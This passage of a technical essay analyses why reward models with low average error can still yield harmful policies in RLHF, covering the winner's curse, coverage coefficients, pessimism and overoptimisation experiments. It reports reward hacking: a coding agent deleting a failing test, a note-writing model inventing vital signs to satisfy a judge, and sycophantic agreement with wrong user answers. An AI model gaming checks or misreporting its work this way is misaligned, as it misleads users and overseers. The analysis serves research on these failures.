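Even a careful developer may see no bad responses in the data. If one in 1,000 responses from the reference policy is bad, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Correcting the reward model is much harder if bad responses come in many kinds and correcting the score of one kind does nothing for the others. With 100 equally likely kinds, seeing each kind at least once would take about 520 draws on average if one could sample bad responses directly, but about 520,000 from the reference policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove more generally that sampling from the reference policy increases the number of labels needed by a factor of about one over the probability of a bad response.

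They also show the effect with a real language model. They asked the openly available Qwen3.8-27B trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and allowed it only two responses, the right answer and the user's. Before optimisation, it chose the user's answer 3.1% of the time. The reward came from a judge, a copy of the same model instructed to reward agreement with the user. Optimising against this judge at β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. They then replaced the judge's scores with the true scores wherever they had a label. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to answers that were already right.

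The judge in that test was wrong by design, but in another of their experiments the error came from a reasonable-looking instruction. A small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor's appointments, and a judge scored the notes for completeness, which included recording vital signs such as blood pressure. The judge therefore overrated notes with invented vital signs. Only 1.6% of the original model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers had another model rewrite the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from the original model, and then trained against the revised judge. The share of notes with three or more inventions rose to 19.8%. The completeness score also rose, while a separate quality rating, from a stronger language model rather than physicians, fell from 0.651 to 0.563.

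### The errors help choose the policy

The reward model's errors influence which responses the trained policy produces, so those responses can't test the reward model independently, as held-out examples can. In the earlier archery example, the responses are the archers and their reward-model scores are the shots.

The uniform bound accounted for this kind of selection by covering every function that training might pick. But policy optimisation picks responses, and the bound does not limit the error on any particular response.

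Suppose that the true rewards of a policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true rewards. The score is the sum of the two. On average the error is zero, so the reward model is unbiased. Now draw n responses and keep the one with the highest score:

| Responses drawn | Average score of the one kept | Its average true reward | Average true reward of the best one |
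|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Suppose a policy selects the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses, and each score is the sum of a true reward and an independent error, both standard normal. The expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal values is 3.24, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. Because the true reward and the error have the same distribution, each contributes half of this on average. The selected response therefore has an average true reward of 2.29 and an average error of +2.29, although the average error over all responses is zero.

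*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect in business decisions, where managers who pick the project with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed. In auctions, the same effect is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

When the true reward and the errors are normally distributed, the share of the gain that is real equals the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the score. This share is one half in the table. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, it would be one tenth, and the best of 1,000 would score 10.2 but have a true reward of 1.0. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

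Sampling more candidates increases the inflation, but slowly. The expected maximum of n standard normals is never more than √(2 ln n), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n sampling. Selection can also favour the responses that the reward model scores less accurately. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. The one bidder who knows its exact value wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. By the same arithmetic, if a reward model scores nine of ten equally good responses with random errors and the tenth exactly, best-of-n sampling almost never selects the tenth.

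### Misleading scores and harmful policies

In the example with normal errors, the mean squared error is 1, more than 400 times as large as in the example with rare bad responses. Yet the selected response gets better with every increase in n, although the winner's curse leads the developer to see a gain of 4.6 when the real gain is 2.3. In the example with rare bad responses, the more accurate reward model led to the worst possible policy, and the user gets a worse response than the untrained policy would have given.

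*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with experiments that compare several treatments, points out that regret depends only on which option the decision-maker selects, not on the estimate attached to it. With 1,000 normal candidates, the selected response falls short of the best one by 3.24 − 2.29 = 0.95. That gap is the whole regret relative to those candidates, and the inflation of 2.3 does not itself add to it.

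In the example with normal errors, higher-scoring responses are better on average, however high the score, whereas in the example with the rare error, only bad responses reach the top score. The quality of the policy therefore depends on whether a very high score is still evidence of a good response, and the average error is a poor guide to that. The frequency of extreme errors also matters, because errors with heavy enough tails can eliminate the gain in true reward even when they are independent of it.

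Acting on a misleading score can also cause harm. Hu and Tang study systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep any change that scores better on a small test set. Suppose a proposed change lowers true performance by 1 point, and the measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The measured change is positive 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 points, so the system records an average gain of about half a point for a change that lowered its true performance by a full point. A system that keeps accepting such changes gets steadily worse even though its recorded performance improves.

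In Hu and Tang's experiments, small language models rewrote their own instructions, choosing among four rewrites at a time. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. When the system reused the same 16 test items, its final score exceeded its accuracy on separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The steady decline that theory allows appeared in exploratory runs but not in the preregistered ones, so in practice reusing test items mostly inflated the score.

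Evaluating the policy with a second reward model, trained on separate data, corrects for the winner's curse. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, they average zero on the selected response, so its score averages the correct 2.29. But this fails when both models make the same mistake. A second model that also overrates invented vital signs will give high scores to the same notes. Adding more models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In Arbuzov's calculation, twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would.

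*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tests this precaution in a simulation of refugee resettlement. Several countries have used predictive models to assign refugees to the cities where they are most likely to find work. In the simulation, no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method, which uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new assignment, still reported employment gains of around 60%. Published studies that used versions of this method on real data had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method would have reported similar gains even if there had been none, but it doesn't show that the published gains were false. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement, 53 relied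 on a model to measure that improvement, and 35 of those used the same model they had optimised against.

### Average error and error at the maximum

A large error in a small region barely affects the average loss, but a policy that maximises the reward model may end up in that region. Bastani and colleagues construct a case where this happens even with unlimited, noiseless, randomly collected data.

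An analyst must choose a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at no dose to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops steeply to 0 at a dose of 1. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin to data from doses spread evenly over the whole range. The best fit has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of about 0.003, so it describes the data very well. The fitted line is highest at a dose of 1, so the analyst chooses that dose and expects a benefit of 0.995, but the patient gets none. A second analyst with a separate dataset would fit the same line and confirm the result. Moving the peak closer to 1 can make the average error arbitrarily small, while the benefit at the chosen dose stays at zero.

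The straight line is partly the cause of this error, since a more flexible model could have captured the drop. But Bastani and colleagues show that flexibility doesn't fully solve the problem. Flexible models need regularisation, a penalty that pulls predictions towards simple values where data is scarce. The resulting bias can be small on the historical data but large at the points optimisation selects.

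Could a sufficiently clever method always get from good predictions to good decisions? Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, prove that it could not. They look at problems such as choosing k people to spread a piece of news, where the value of a choice is the number of people it reaches and anyone reached twice counts once. Such functions are easy to learn: from a moderate number of examples, one can predict the value of nearly all choices to within any fixed percentage. They are also easy to optimise for anyone who can look up the value of any choice, since adding the most useful person at each step achieves at least 63% of the maximum. Yet from a moderate number of random examples alone, no method can guarantee any fixed percentage of the maximum. This holds whichever distribution the examples come from, and however much computing time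 the method has. ("Moderate" here means that the number grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.)

The proof constructs a case in which the examples don't reveal the best choice. A small share of the people are divided into groups. Members of one group reach mostly different audiences, so choosing all of them is very effective, while in the other groups the audiences overlap heavily. A small random sample contains too few members of each group for the overlap to show. A large sample almost certainly includes enough people from outside the groups, the "masking" set, to reach everyone. Nearly every example therefore has the same value whichever group is the good one, so a model can predict nearly all values correctly without any information about which group to choose.

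This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that human preferences have this structure. Balkanski and colleagues also prove positive results for simpler functions. For example, if each person's contribution adds to the total, random examples are enough to make a nearly optimal choice. If a choice is worth as much as its best member, good optimisation is possible even when the function can't be recovered. So accurate prediction is not sufficient for good optimisation, and it is not always necessary.

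Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* that, for several standard algorithms, it is sufficient for the fitted function to be accurate at the points the optimiser visits. These algorithms include the step-by-step method for the news problem and gradient descent on convex functions. This requirement is much weaker than accuracy everywhere. For a language model, it would mean accuracy on the responses that come up during training. But the optimiser's path depends on the fitted function, so a developer who collects all the labels first has to guess where the path will go.

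### What several steps add

In the one-step setting, part of the supervised guarantee still holds, because the policy changes the responses but not where the prompts come from. With several steps, the policy also affects which situations it faces later. A chatbot's first answer affects what the user asks next. If a coding agent deletes a failing test early on, it does the rest of its work in a project where every remaining test passes, a situation that annotators may never have seen.

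Small changes in behaviour also multiply over a sequence of actions. Suppose a new policy takes each of its preferred actions twice as often as the reference policy does. A sequence of 20 such actions is then 2 to the power of 20, or about a million, times as likely under the new policy. The reference policy would almost never have produced the whole sequence, even if each step in it is common.

The winner's curse also accumulates over steps. If a task has ten steps, with ten equally good actions at each, and the reward model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the ten errors at each step averages 0.154. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action then has an expected total score of 1.54, although its true advantage is zero. If a policy ignores the scores, the errors mostly cancel, and its total score is typically within about 0.3 of the truth.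 The overestimate for the first policy grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the typical error for the second grows only with the square root of that number.

If the reward model scores one situation late in a task too highly, the error can also distort the policy's choices at every earlier step, because any action that makes that situation more likely gains expected score. In the one-step setting, an error affects only the response with the wrong score.

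This problem appeared in early work on learning from human comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learned to play simple video games from people's judgements of short clips. When the researchers collected all the judgements at the start of training instead of throughout, the agents performed poorly, which the paper attributes to the change in the situations they encountered as they learned. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes maximised a reward model that captured only part of good play, and so learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

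## What coverage of the data brings a guarantee back?

Low average error leads to a good policy if the labelled data give enough weight to the responses that matter. The guarantee multiplies the reward model's error by a factor that can be close to 1 or in the billions, depending on which policies the data have to cover, how long the responses are, and how varied the reward functions under consideration are.

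### The change of measure

The density ratio connects the reward model's average error over the data distribution, which a test can measure, to its average error over the policy's own responses. Write D for the data distribution, P for the policy distribution, w(x, y) for P(x, y)/D(x, y), and e(x, y) for the error r̂(x, y) − r\*(x, y). A response with w = 3 turns up three times as often under the policy as in the data, so counting it three times in the data gives the policy's average:

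Ĵ(π) − J(π) = the average of e over P = the average of w × e over D.

This step is exact. It requires only that every response the policy can produce has some chance of appearing in the data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors. The average of a product is never more than the product of the two root mean squares, so

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ √C(π) × (the root-mean-square error over D),

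where C(π) is the average of w² over D. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove this bound for RLHF and call √C(π) the coverage coefficient. They write it as √(1 + χ²), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over D. The two forms agree because w averages 1.

C(π) is also the average density ratio over the policy's own responses, which is often the easiest way to calculate it. If the policy matches the data, C(π) is 1 and the error doesn't change. If the data come from the reference policy, the earlier policy that keeps only 1% of those responses has a density ratio of 100 on every response it keeps, so its coefficient is √100, or 10.

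The example of rare, overrated responses provides a check. At β = 20, bad responses go from 0.1% of the data to 95.7% of the policy's output, a density ratio of 957, while the ratio for good responses falls to 0.04. C(π) is therefore 0.001 × 957² plus a negligible term from the good responses, or 915, and the coefficient √C(π) is 30.25. The root-mean-square error is √0.00225, or 0.0474. Their product is 1.43, which equals the gap between the policy's average score of 0.478 and its average true reward of −0.957.

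The match is close because Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality when the errors are proportional to the weights, and this policy has moved nearly all its probability onto the only responses with an error. The bound is much looser when errors are spread over all responses. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives C(π) = 1,000²/1,999, or about 500. With a root-mean-square error of 1, the bound on the gap is 22.4, but the actual gap was 2.29.

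### Prompts, sampling and clipping

The coefficient also rises when users send different prompts from those that annotators saw. Tang and colleagues show that √C(π) is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. The prompt factor is the root mean square of the density ratio between the users' prompts and the labelled prompts. The policy factor is the same quantity for responses, taken at whichever prompt makes it largest.

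Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of users' prompts, and the mix of prompts within each subject is the same in both. The prompt factor is √(0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.556²), or 1.67. If the policy produces only the top 1% of the reference policy's responses to each prompt, the policy factor is 10 and the product is 16.7. A root-mean-square error of 0.02 could then lead to a gap of 0.33. Separating the factors helps the developer diagnose the problem, since labelling more mathematics prompts can reduce the prompt factor without changing the policy.

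In practice, a developer estimates the policy's average score from a finite number of responses and subtracts a KL penalty. The penalty uses log density ratios, which developers often clip to lie between −c and c so that a few extreme responses don't dominate. Tang and colleagues split the difference between the resulting figure and the true objective into three parts:

- The sampling error comes from using n prompts with k responses each. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most (1 + 2τc) × [√(ln(4/δ)/2n) + √(ln(4/δ)/2nk)], where τ is the weight of the KL penalty.
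- The reward shift error is the gap bounded above, at most √C(π) times the root-mean-square error.
- The clipping error is at most τ times the average amount by which clipping changes a log ratio.

With 10,000 prompts, 4 responses each, τ = 0.05, c = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is at most 0.044. A million prompts would reduce this bound to 0.0044. The reward shift error in the mathematics example could still be 0.33, because evaluating more responses with the same reward model does not correct its scores.

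The bound above applies to a policy fixed before the evaluation. Tang and colleagues also use the PAC-Bayesian approach to prove a version for a policy chosen afterwards. If the developer evaluates 20 saved versions of the policy and keeps one, the sampling error in the example rises from 0.044 to 0.060. As in supervised learning, the added error from choosing among candidates grows only with the logarithm of their number, but the multiplier on the reward model's error has no such logarithm.

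### From the gap to regret

The bound on the gap leads to a bound on regret. As before, let π̂ be the policy with the highest average score and π\* the best available policy. By the same steps as in the earlier chain of inequalities, the regret is at most the sum of the gaps between score and true reward for these two policies. The change of measure applies to each gap:

regret ≤ ( √C(π\*) + √C(π̂) ) × (the root-mean-square error over D).

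The sum of the two policies' coverage coefficients replaces the 2 in the supervised bound of 2ε. If both policies stayed as close to the data as possible, each coefficient would be 1 and the bound would again be 2ε. In the example of rare, overrated responses, the coefficient is 31.6 for a policy trained without a penalty and almost exactly 1 for the best policy. The bound on regret is 1.55, and the actual regret is 1.

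The data must meet very different requirements for the two coefficients. The best policy is unknown but doesn't depend on the labels, whereas the learned policy does. A guarantee made before training must therefore bound the learned policy's coefficient for every policy that training might produce.

Lee and colleagues define a version of this requirement for policies that always give the highest-scoring response. For each prompt, they consider the responses that at least one function in the class ranks first, and pick the one the reference policy is least likely to produce. The all-policy coverage is one divided by that response's probability, averaged over prompts. If the class is flexible enough to rank any response first, a single response with a probability of one in a million raises the value for that prompt to a million.

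### Long responses

Coverage coefficients grow exponentially with the length of a response, because small changes in probability multiply over its tokens (words or pieces of words) as they do over a sequence of actions. Suppose that at each token, the trained policy avoids a set of continuations that the reference policy chooses 4.8% of the time, and keeps the relative probabilities of the others the same. Each remaining token becomes about 1.05 times as likely, so a response of 200 such tokens becomes 1.05 to the power of 200, or about 17,000, times as likely.

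| Length in tokens | Density ratio | Coverage coefficient | Root-mean-square error needed for a gap of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 17,000 | 131 | 0.0008 |
| 500 | 39 billion | 200,000 | 0.0000005 |

Only one in 17,000 of the reference policy's 200-token responses avoids all of those continuations. An ordinary dataset of reference responses might therefore contain only one or two that resemble the new policy's output, even though the policies differ by just 5% at each token.

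The bound applies to any reward model with the given average error, including one whose entire error falls on those one or two responses. A real reward model might score the new responses accurately. For example, if the avoided continuations were spelling mistakes, a model that has learned to penalise each mistake could probably accurately score a text with no mistakes. Including this in the theory requires an assumption about which errors are possible.

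### Coverage of features

The change of measure allows the error to be any function at all. If the reward model and the true reward both belong to a known class, only the differences between functions in that class can occur as errors. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define a coefficient that depends on the class. For each reward function r in the class, it compares two quantities:

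- the average error of r in predicting how much better the target policy's responses are than those of a fixed comparison policy;
- the root-mean-square error of r in the reward differences between labelled pairs.

The coefficient is the largest value of the first quantity divided by the second. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives the same definition for prompts and responses. The definition uses differences in reward because comparisons provide information only about those differences. If the comparison policy is one of the two that supplied the labelled pairs, the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest density ratio, and it can be far smaller.

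When the reward is linear, the coefficient can be much smaller than the density ratio. Suppose the reward of a summary is θ times its length, with θ unknown, and the lengths in labelled pairs typically differ by 20 words. If the estimate of θ is off by Δ, the error in the predicted reward difference on those pairs is typically 20Δ. If the policy writes summaries 60 words longer than the comparison policy's, the error in its estimated advantage is 60Δ. The coefficient is the ratio of these errors, which is 3. It is still 3 if no labelled summary is as long as the policy's, even though the density ratio is then infinite.

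With several features, such as length, politeness and number of examples, the reward is a weighted sum θ · φ(x, y), where φ is the list of features. Let m be the policy's average features minus the comparison policy's, and let Σ be the average of dd′, where d is the column of feature differences in a labelled pair and d′ is d written as a row. The coefficient is then at most √(m′Σ⁻¹m), which for length alone is again 60/20. It is large when the policy changes a feature that barely varies within labelled pairs. If the two responses in every pair are equally polite, the data contain no information about the value of politeness, and a policy that becomes more polite has no guarantee.

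This guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the class contains the true reward, because covering features instead of responses means relying on the reward model's form in places where nobody has checked it. In the earlier example where summaries improve up to 100 words and then get worse, a straight line fits all the labelled data perfectly. The feature coefficient for 150-word summaries is modest, but the line's predictions for them are wrong because the true reward isn't a line.

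*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies the linear theory to language models by taking φ to be the network without its last layer. It holds φ fixed, although InstructGPT's training also adjusted it. The paper's bound on the error in θ is of order √(d/n) divided by the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features, 33,000 comparisons and scores between −1 and 1, that comes to 3.4, before multiplying by any coverage coefficient. The theorem still shows how the error depends on the data, but its numerical value is not useful at this scale.

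### Pessimism

The regret bound has one coefficient for the best policy and another for the learned policy. A method called pessimism removes the second by lowering the estimated value of any policy whose value is uncertain given the data. This removes the incentive to choose a policy just because the reward model might overestimate its value.

Suppose annotators have compared response B with response A 10,000 times, and response C with A only once. The true rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. The developer fixes A's score at 0 and lets the others range from −2 to 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning its one comparison. If it wins, the best fit gives B a score of about 1 and C the maximum score of 2. The policy then chooses C, with a regret of 2. The average regret is therefore at least 0.27 × 2, or 0.54, and more comparisons between A and B cannot bring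 it below that. The reward model's average error on the labelled comparisons is still tiny, because C appears in only one of the 10,001.

Zhan and colleagues' method would proceed as follows:

1. Fit the reward model in the usual way, by minimising the log loss.
2. Keep every reward function in the class whose total log loss is within a fixed allowance of the minimum.
3. For each policy, find the function in this set that gives it the lowest value relative to the comparison policy.
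4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Suppose the allowance is 3 and A is the comparison policy. Lowering C's score from 2 all the way to −2 adds only 2 to the total log loss, so C's lowest value is −2. Lowering B's score from 1 to about 0.94 uses the whole allowance, because 10,000 comparisons contradict the change. The lowest values are therefore 0 for A, about 0.94 for B and −2 for C, so the method chooses B and the regret is zero.

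Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is possible with linear rewards. In a problem they construct with four possible responses, the policy that trusts the best fit has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons greater than one. The regret of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For linear rewards, step 3 also has an explicit solution, which is the policy's estimated value minus a penalty proportional to √(m′Σ⁻¹m), the feature coefficient from before. (A small added term keeps the penalty finite when some feature never varies.)

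The proof that pessimism works is short. Write L(π) for the lowest value of π in step 3, and measure all values relative to the comparison policy. If the true reward is in the set, which a suitable allowance makes very likely, then

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π\*) ≥ J(π\*) − (coefficient of π\*) × ξ,

where ξ is the largest root-mean-square error, over labelled pairs, of any function in the set. The first inequality holds because the lowest value in a set containing the truth can't exceed the true value. The second holds because step 4 chose π̂ for its high L. The third is the change of measure, applied to the best policy alone. The learned policy's coefficient never appears, because the first inequality holds however far the learned policy is from the data.

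Lee and colleagues compare the two guarantees. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is γ after allowing for offsets that depend only on the prompt, the policy that maximizes the learned reward has a regret of at most 2γ√(C − 1), where C is the all-policy coverage. With pessimism, C(π\*) replaces C in the bound. Suppose γ is 0.05, and the reference policy gives the best response 10% of the time and the rarest response that could rank first one time in a million. The bound without pessimism is then 100, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the bound with pessimism is 0.3.

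No single long response has a probability close to 10%, so for language models a guarantee relative to the very best response is usually useless. But π\* can be any policy in these proofs. A policy that draws from the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, as judged by the true reward, has a coefficient of 10 however long the responses are. If ξ is 0.01, the pessimistic policy is at most 0.1 worse than that policy. When π\* is the policy that supplied the comparison responses, Zhan and colleagues' coefficient is zero, so with high probability the pessimistic policy is at least as good as π\*.

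Pessimism also avoids the rare, overrated responses. Lee and colleagues' version values each policy at its average score minus γ√(C(π) − 1). Always giving a bad response scores 0.5, but with γ = 0.047 and C(π) = 1,000, the penalty is 1.5. The adjusted value is therefore about −1, which happens to match the true value. Always giving a good response has an adjusted value of about −0.002, so the method chooses that policy.

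Pessimism penalises rare responses even when they are excellent. If the responses that made up 0.1% of the data had really been worth 0.5, a developer using the same γ would still have rejected them and lost 0.5. This loss is consistent with the theorem, because the data would then have barely covered the best policy.

These guarantees also have conditions that are hard to check. People's choices have to follow the assumed preference model, and in Zhan and colleagues' theorem the class of reward models has to contain the true reward. Their bound also includes a factor κ, which converts errors in predicted choices into errors in rewards. It equals one over the smallest slope of the curve that links reward differences to choice probabilities. If the rewards of any two responses differ by at most 1, κ is about 5. If they can differ by 5, κ is about 150, because almost everyone makes the same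 choice when the difference is that large, so the labels carry little information about its size.

The method is also hard to carry out exactly. Zhan and colleagues say their steps 3 and 4 are computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the set with a penalty. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks and regard InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the original policy as a practical substitute. Lee and colleagues' version requires the developer to know an upper bound on γ, which depends on how badly the best function in the class fits the true reward. If the developer sets γ too low, the pessimistic values may be too high and the proof fails.

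### What no method can avoid

A cleverer algorithm can't remove the coverage factor in general. Lee and colleagues prove that for every learning method there is some problem on which its expected regret is at least

(1/48) × [ √(Cε₀) + R√(C log₂|F| / n) ].

Here n is the number of labels, R is the largest possible reward, |F| is the number of functions in the class and ε₀ is the mean squared error of the best one. C bounds the all-policy coverage, so the result applies even when the data cover every policy equally well. Pessimism has an upper bound of the same form, up to constants, when the number of responses per prompt is limited.

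In the proof, every prompt has two responses, and the reference policy gives one of them with probability 1/C. The rarer response is slightly better than the common one on some prompts and slightly worse on others, with no pattern that predicts which. If C is 100, only one label in 100 is informative, and the informative labels are spread over many prompts. Any method therefore has to guess on a substantial share of prompts.

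For some of the prompts, the class contains functions that give the right answer, and more labels help. For the rest, every function in the class assigns the two responses the same value. The construction adds prompts of this second kind as n grows, so that for each one it remains hard to tell which response is better. This produces the term √(Cε₀), which does not shrink with more labels. The bound applies to every method that turns the data into a policy, including methods that ignore the class.

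The constants are small. With R = 1, C = 100, ε₀ = 0.0003, about a million functions and a million labels, the theorem guarantees only that expected regret is at least 0.0045. The theorem is useful because it shows that regret must grow with the square root of C in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues have a similar result for linear rewards. No method can improve by more than a constant factor on their pessimistic policy's dependence on the number of features, the number of comparisons and the feature coverage.

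The lower bound also depends on measuring the misfit by its average. In the example, the mean squared error is only 0.0003, even though the errors on the rarer responses to half of the prompts are 0.245. Lee and colleagues point out that their result therefore doesn't contradict earlier work in which the best function is within a known distance of the truth on every response. In that setting, suitable methods can avoid multiplying the misfit by the coverage factor.

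### Coverage over several steps

When a task has several steps, the coverage needed depends on the kind of feedback. Suppose a task has two steps with a choice between A and B at each, and the labelled attempts are AB and BA in equal numbers. Each option appears in half of the attempts at each step, so a policy that always picks A has a density ratio of only 2 at each step. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 at both steps, AB and BA have the same total, and annotators who compare them split evenly. They would also split evenly if the values were swapped. No number of these comparisons can therefore show whether AA or BB is better, although one is worth 2 and the other 0.

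Zhan and colleagues prove that this is a general problem with comparisons of whole attempts. Even when the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards and the data covers each step well, regret can stay above a fixed level however much data there is. A guarantee requires coverage of whole attempts, and a density ratio of C at each of H steps can compound to C to the power of H. If people instead compare single actions by their long-run value, coverage of situations and actions is enough, as long as the best action is usually better than the alternatives by a clear margin.

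Per-step coverage is also enough when the developer knows how accurate the reward model is at each step. Suppose a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ here is a discount factor below 1. If no situation and action is ever more than K times as likely under the policy as in the data, the average absolute error at each step is at most K times its average over the data. Adding up the steps gives

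|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ K × (the average absolute error over D) / (1 − γ).

With K = 5, an average error of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the gap is at most 0.5. If the same K holds for both the learned policy and the best one, the regret is at most 1, out of a possible total of 100 for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound now grows linearly with the number of steps, here a factor of 100, instead of exponentially.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) proves a multi-step bound of this kind for EPIC, a distance between rewards. EPIC first standardises the two rewards to remove differences, such as a change of scale, that don't affect which policy is best. If a policy is optimal for one reward, its regret under the other is at most an amount that tends to zero as the EPIC distance does. The proof converts a bound based on the average absolute difference into one based on EPIC. The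 result holds for finite problems and for continuous ones with sufficiently smooth rewards.

A later paper, *STARC* (2023), generalises this bound on absolute regret but argues that regret should be measured as a fraction of the gap in return between the best and worst policies. If that gap is only 1 in some environment, a policy with a regret of 1 is the worst one possible. *STARC* proves that EPIC gives no comparable guarantee for this relative regret. It also proves that a large EPIC distance doesn't imply a large worst-case regret, so the distance can't reliably identify bad reward models either.

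Pessimism also gives a guarantee when decisions span several steps. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study an agent that learns from a fixed record of situations and actions, only some of which have reward labels. With a pessimistic linear reward model, their regret bound is the sum of two terms. The first depends on how well the record shows what each action leads to, and more labels can't change it. The second is the reward model's uncertainty over the situations and actions the best policy would encounter, multiplied by 2/(1 − γ) and a confidence factor. Uncertainty about situations the best policy never reaches doesn't affect this second term, which matters when choosing what to label.

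## How large is the gap in experiments?

In experiments, the gap between a reward model's score and the true reward ranges from negligible to large enough to leave a policy worse than it was before training. Mild optimisation, such as picking the best of 16 responses, usually helps. Long reinforcement learning against a weak reward model can undo part or all of the gain.

Measuring the gap requires the true reward, so many studies use a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels comparisons, and a smaller "proxy" reward model learns from those labels. The researchers then optimise a policy against the proxy and score the policy's outputs with the gold model.

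### The gold score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They then optimised language models against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Researchers call this later stage overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

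Two simple formulas fit the gold scores well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in gold score is

d × (α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d × (α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Once either curve falls below zero, the policy is worse than the reference policy.

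In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence grows slowly with the number of responses, n. It equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and falls only to 1.16 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n gain after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

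These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less orderly. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters selected these answers:

| Responses drawn | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
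| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Because the average gold score fell, the proxies must have made errors besides the independent, normally distributed ones in the earlier example. With only those errors, the selected response kept improving however many candidates there were, and Gao and colleagues prove that the gold score must always rise with the proxy score. Their explanation for the fall is that optimisation leads to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as extremely long answers, where the proxy's scores are no longer a good guide.

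More data reduced the problem, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of data.

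A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though.

### How much does more preference data help?

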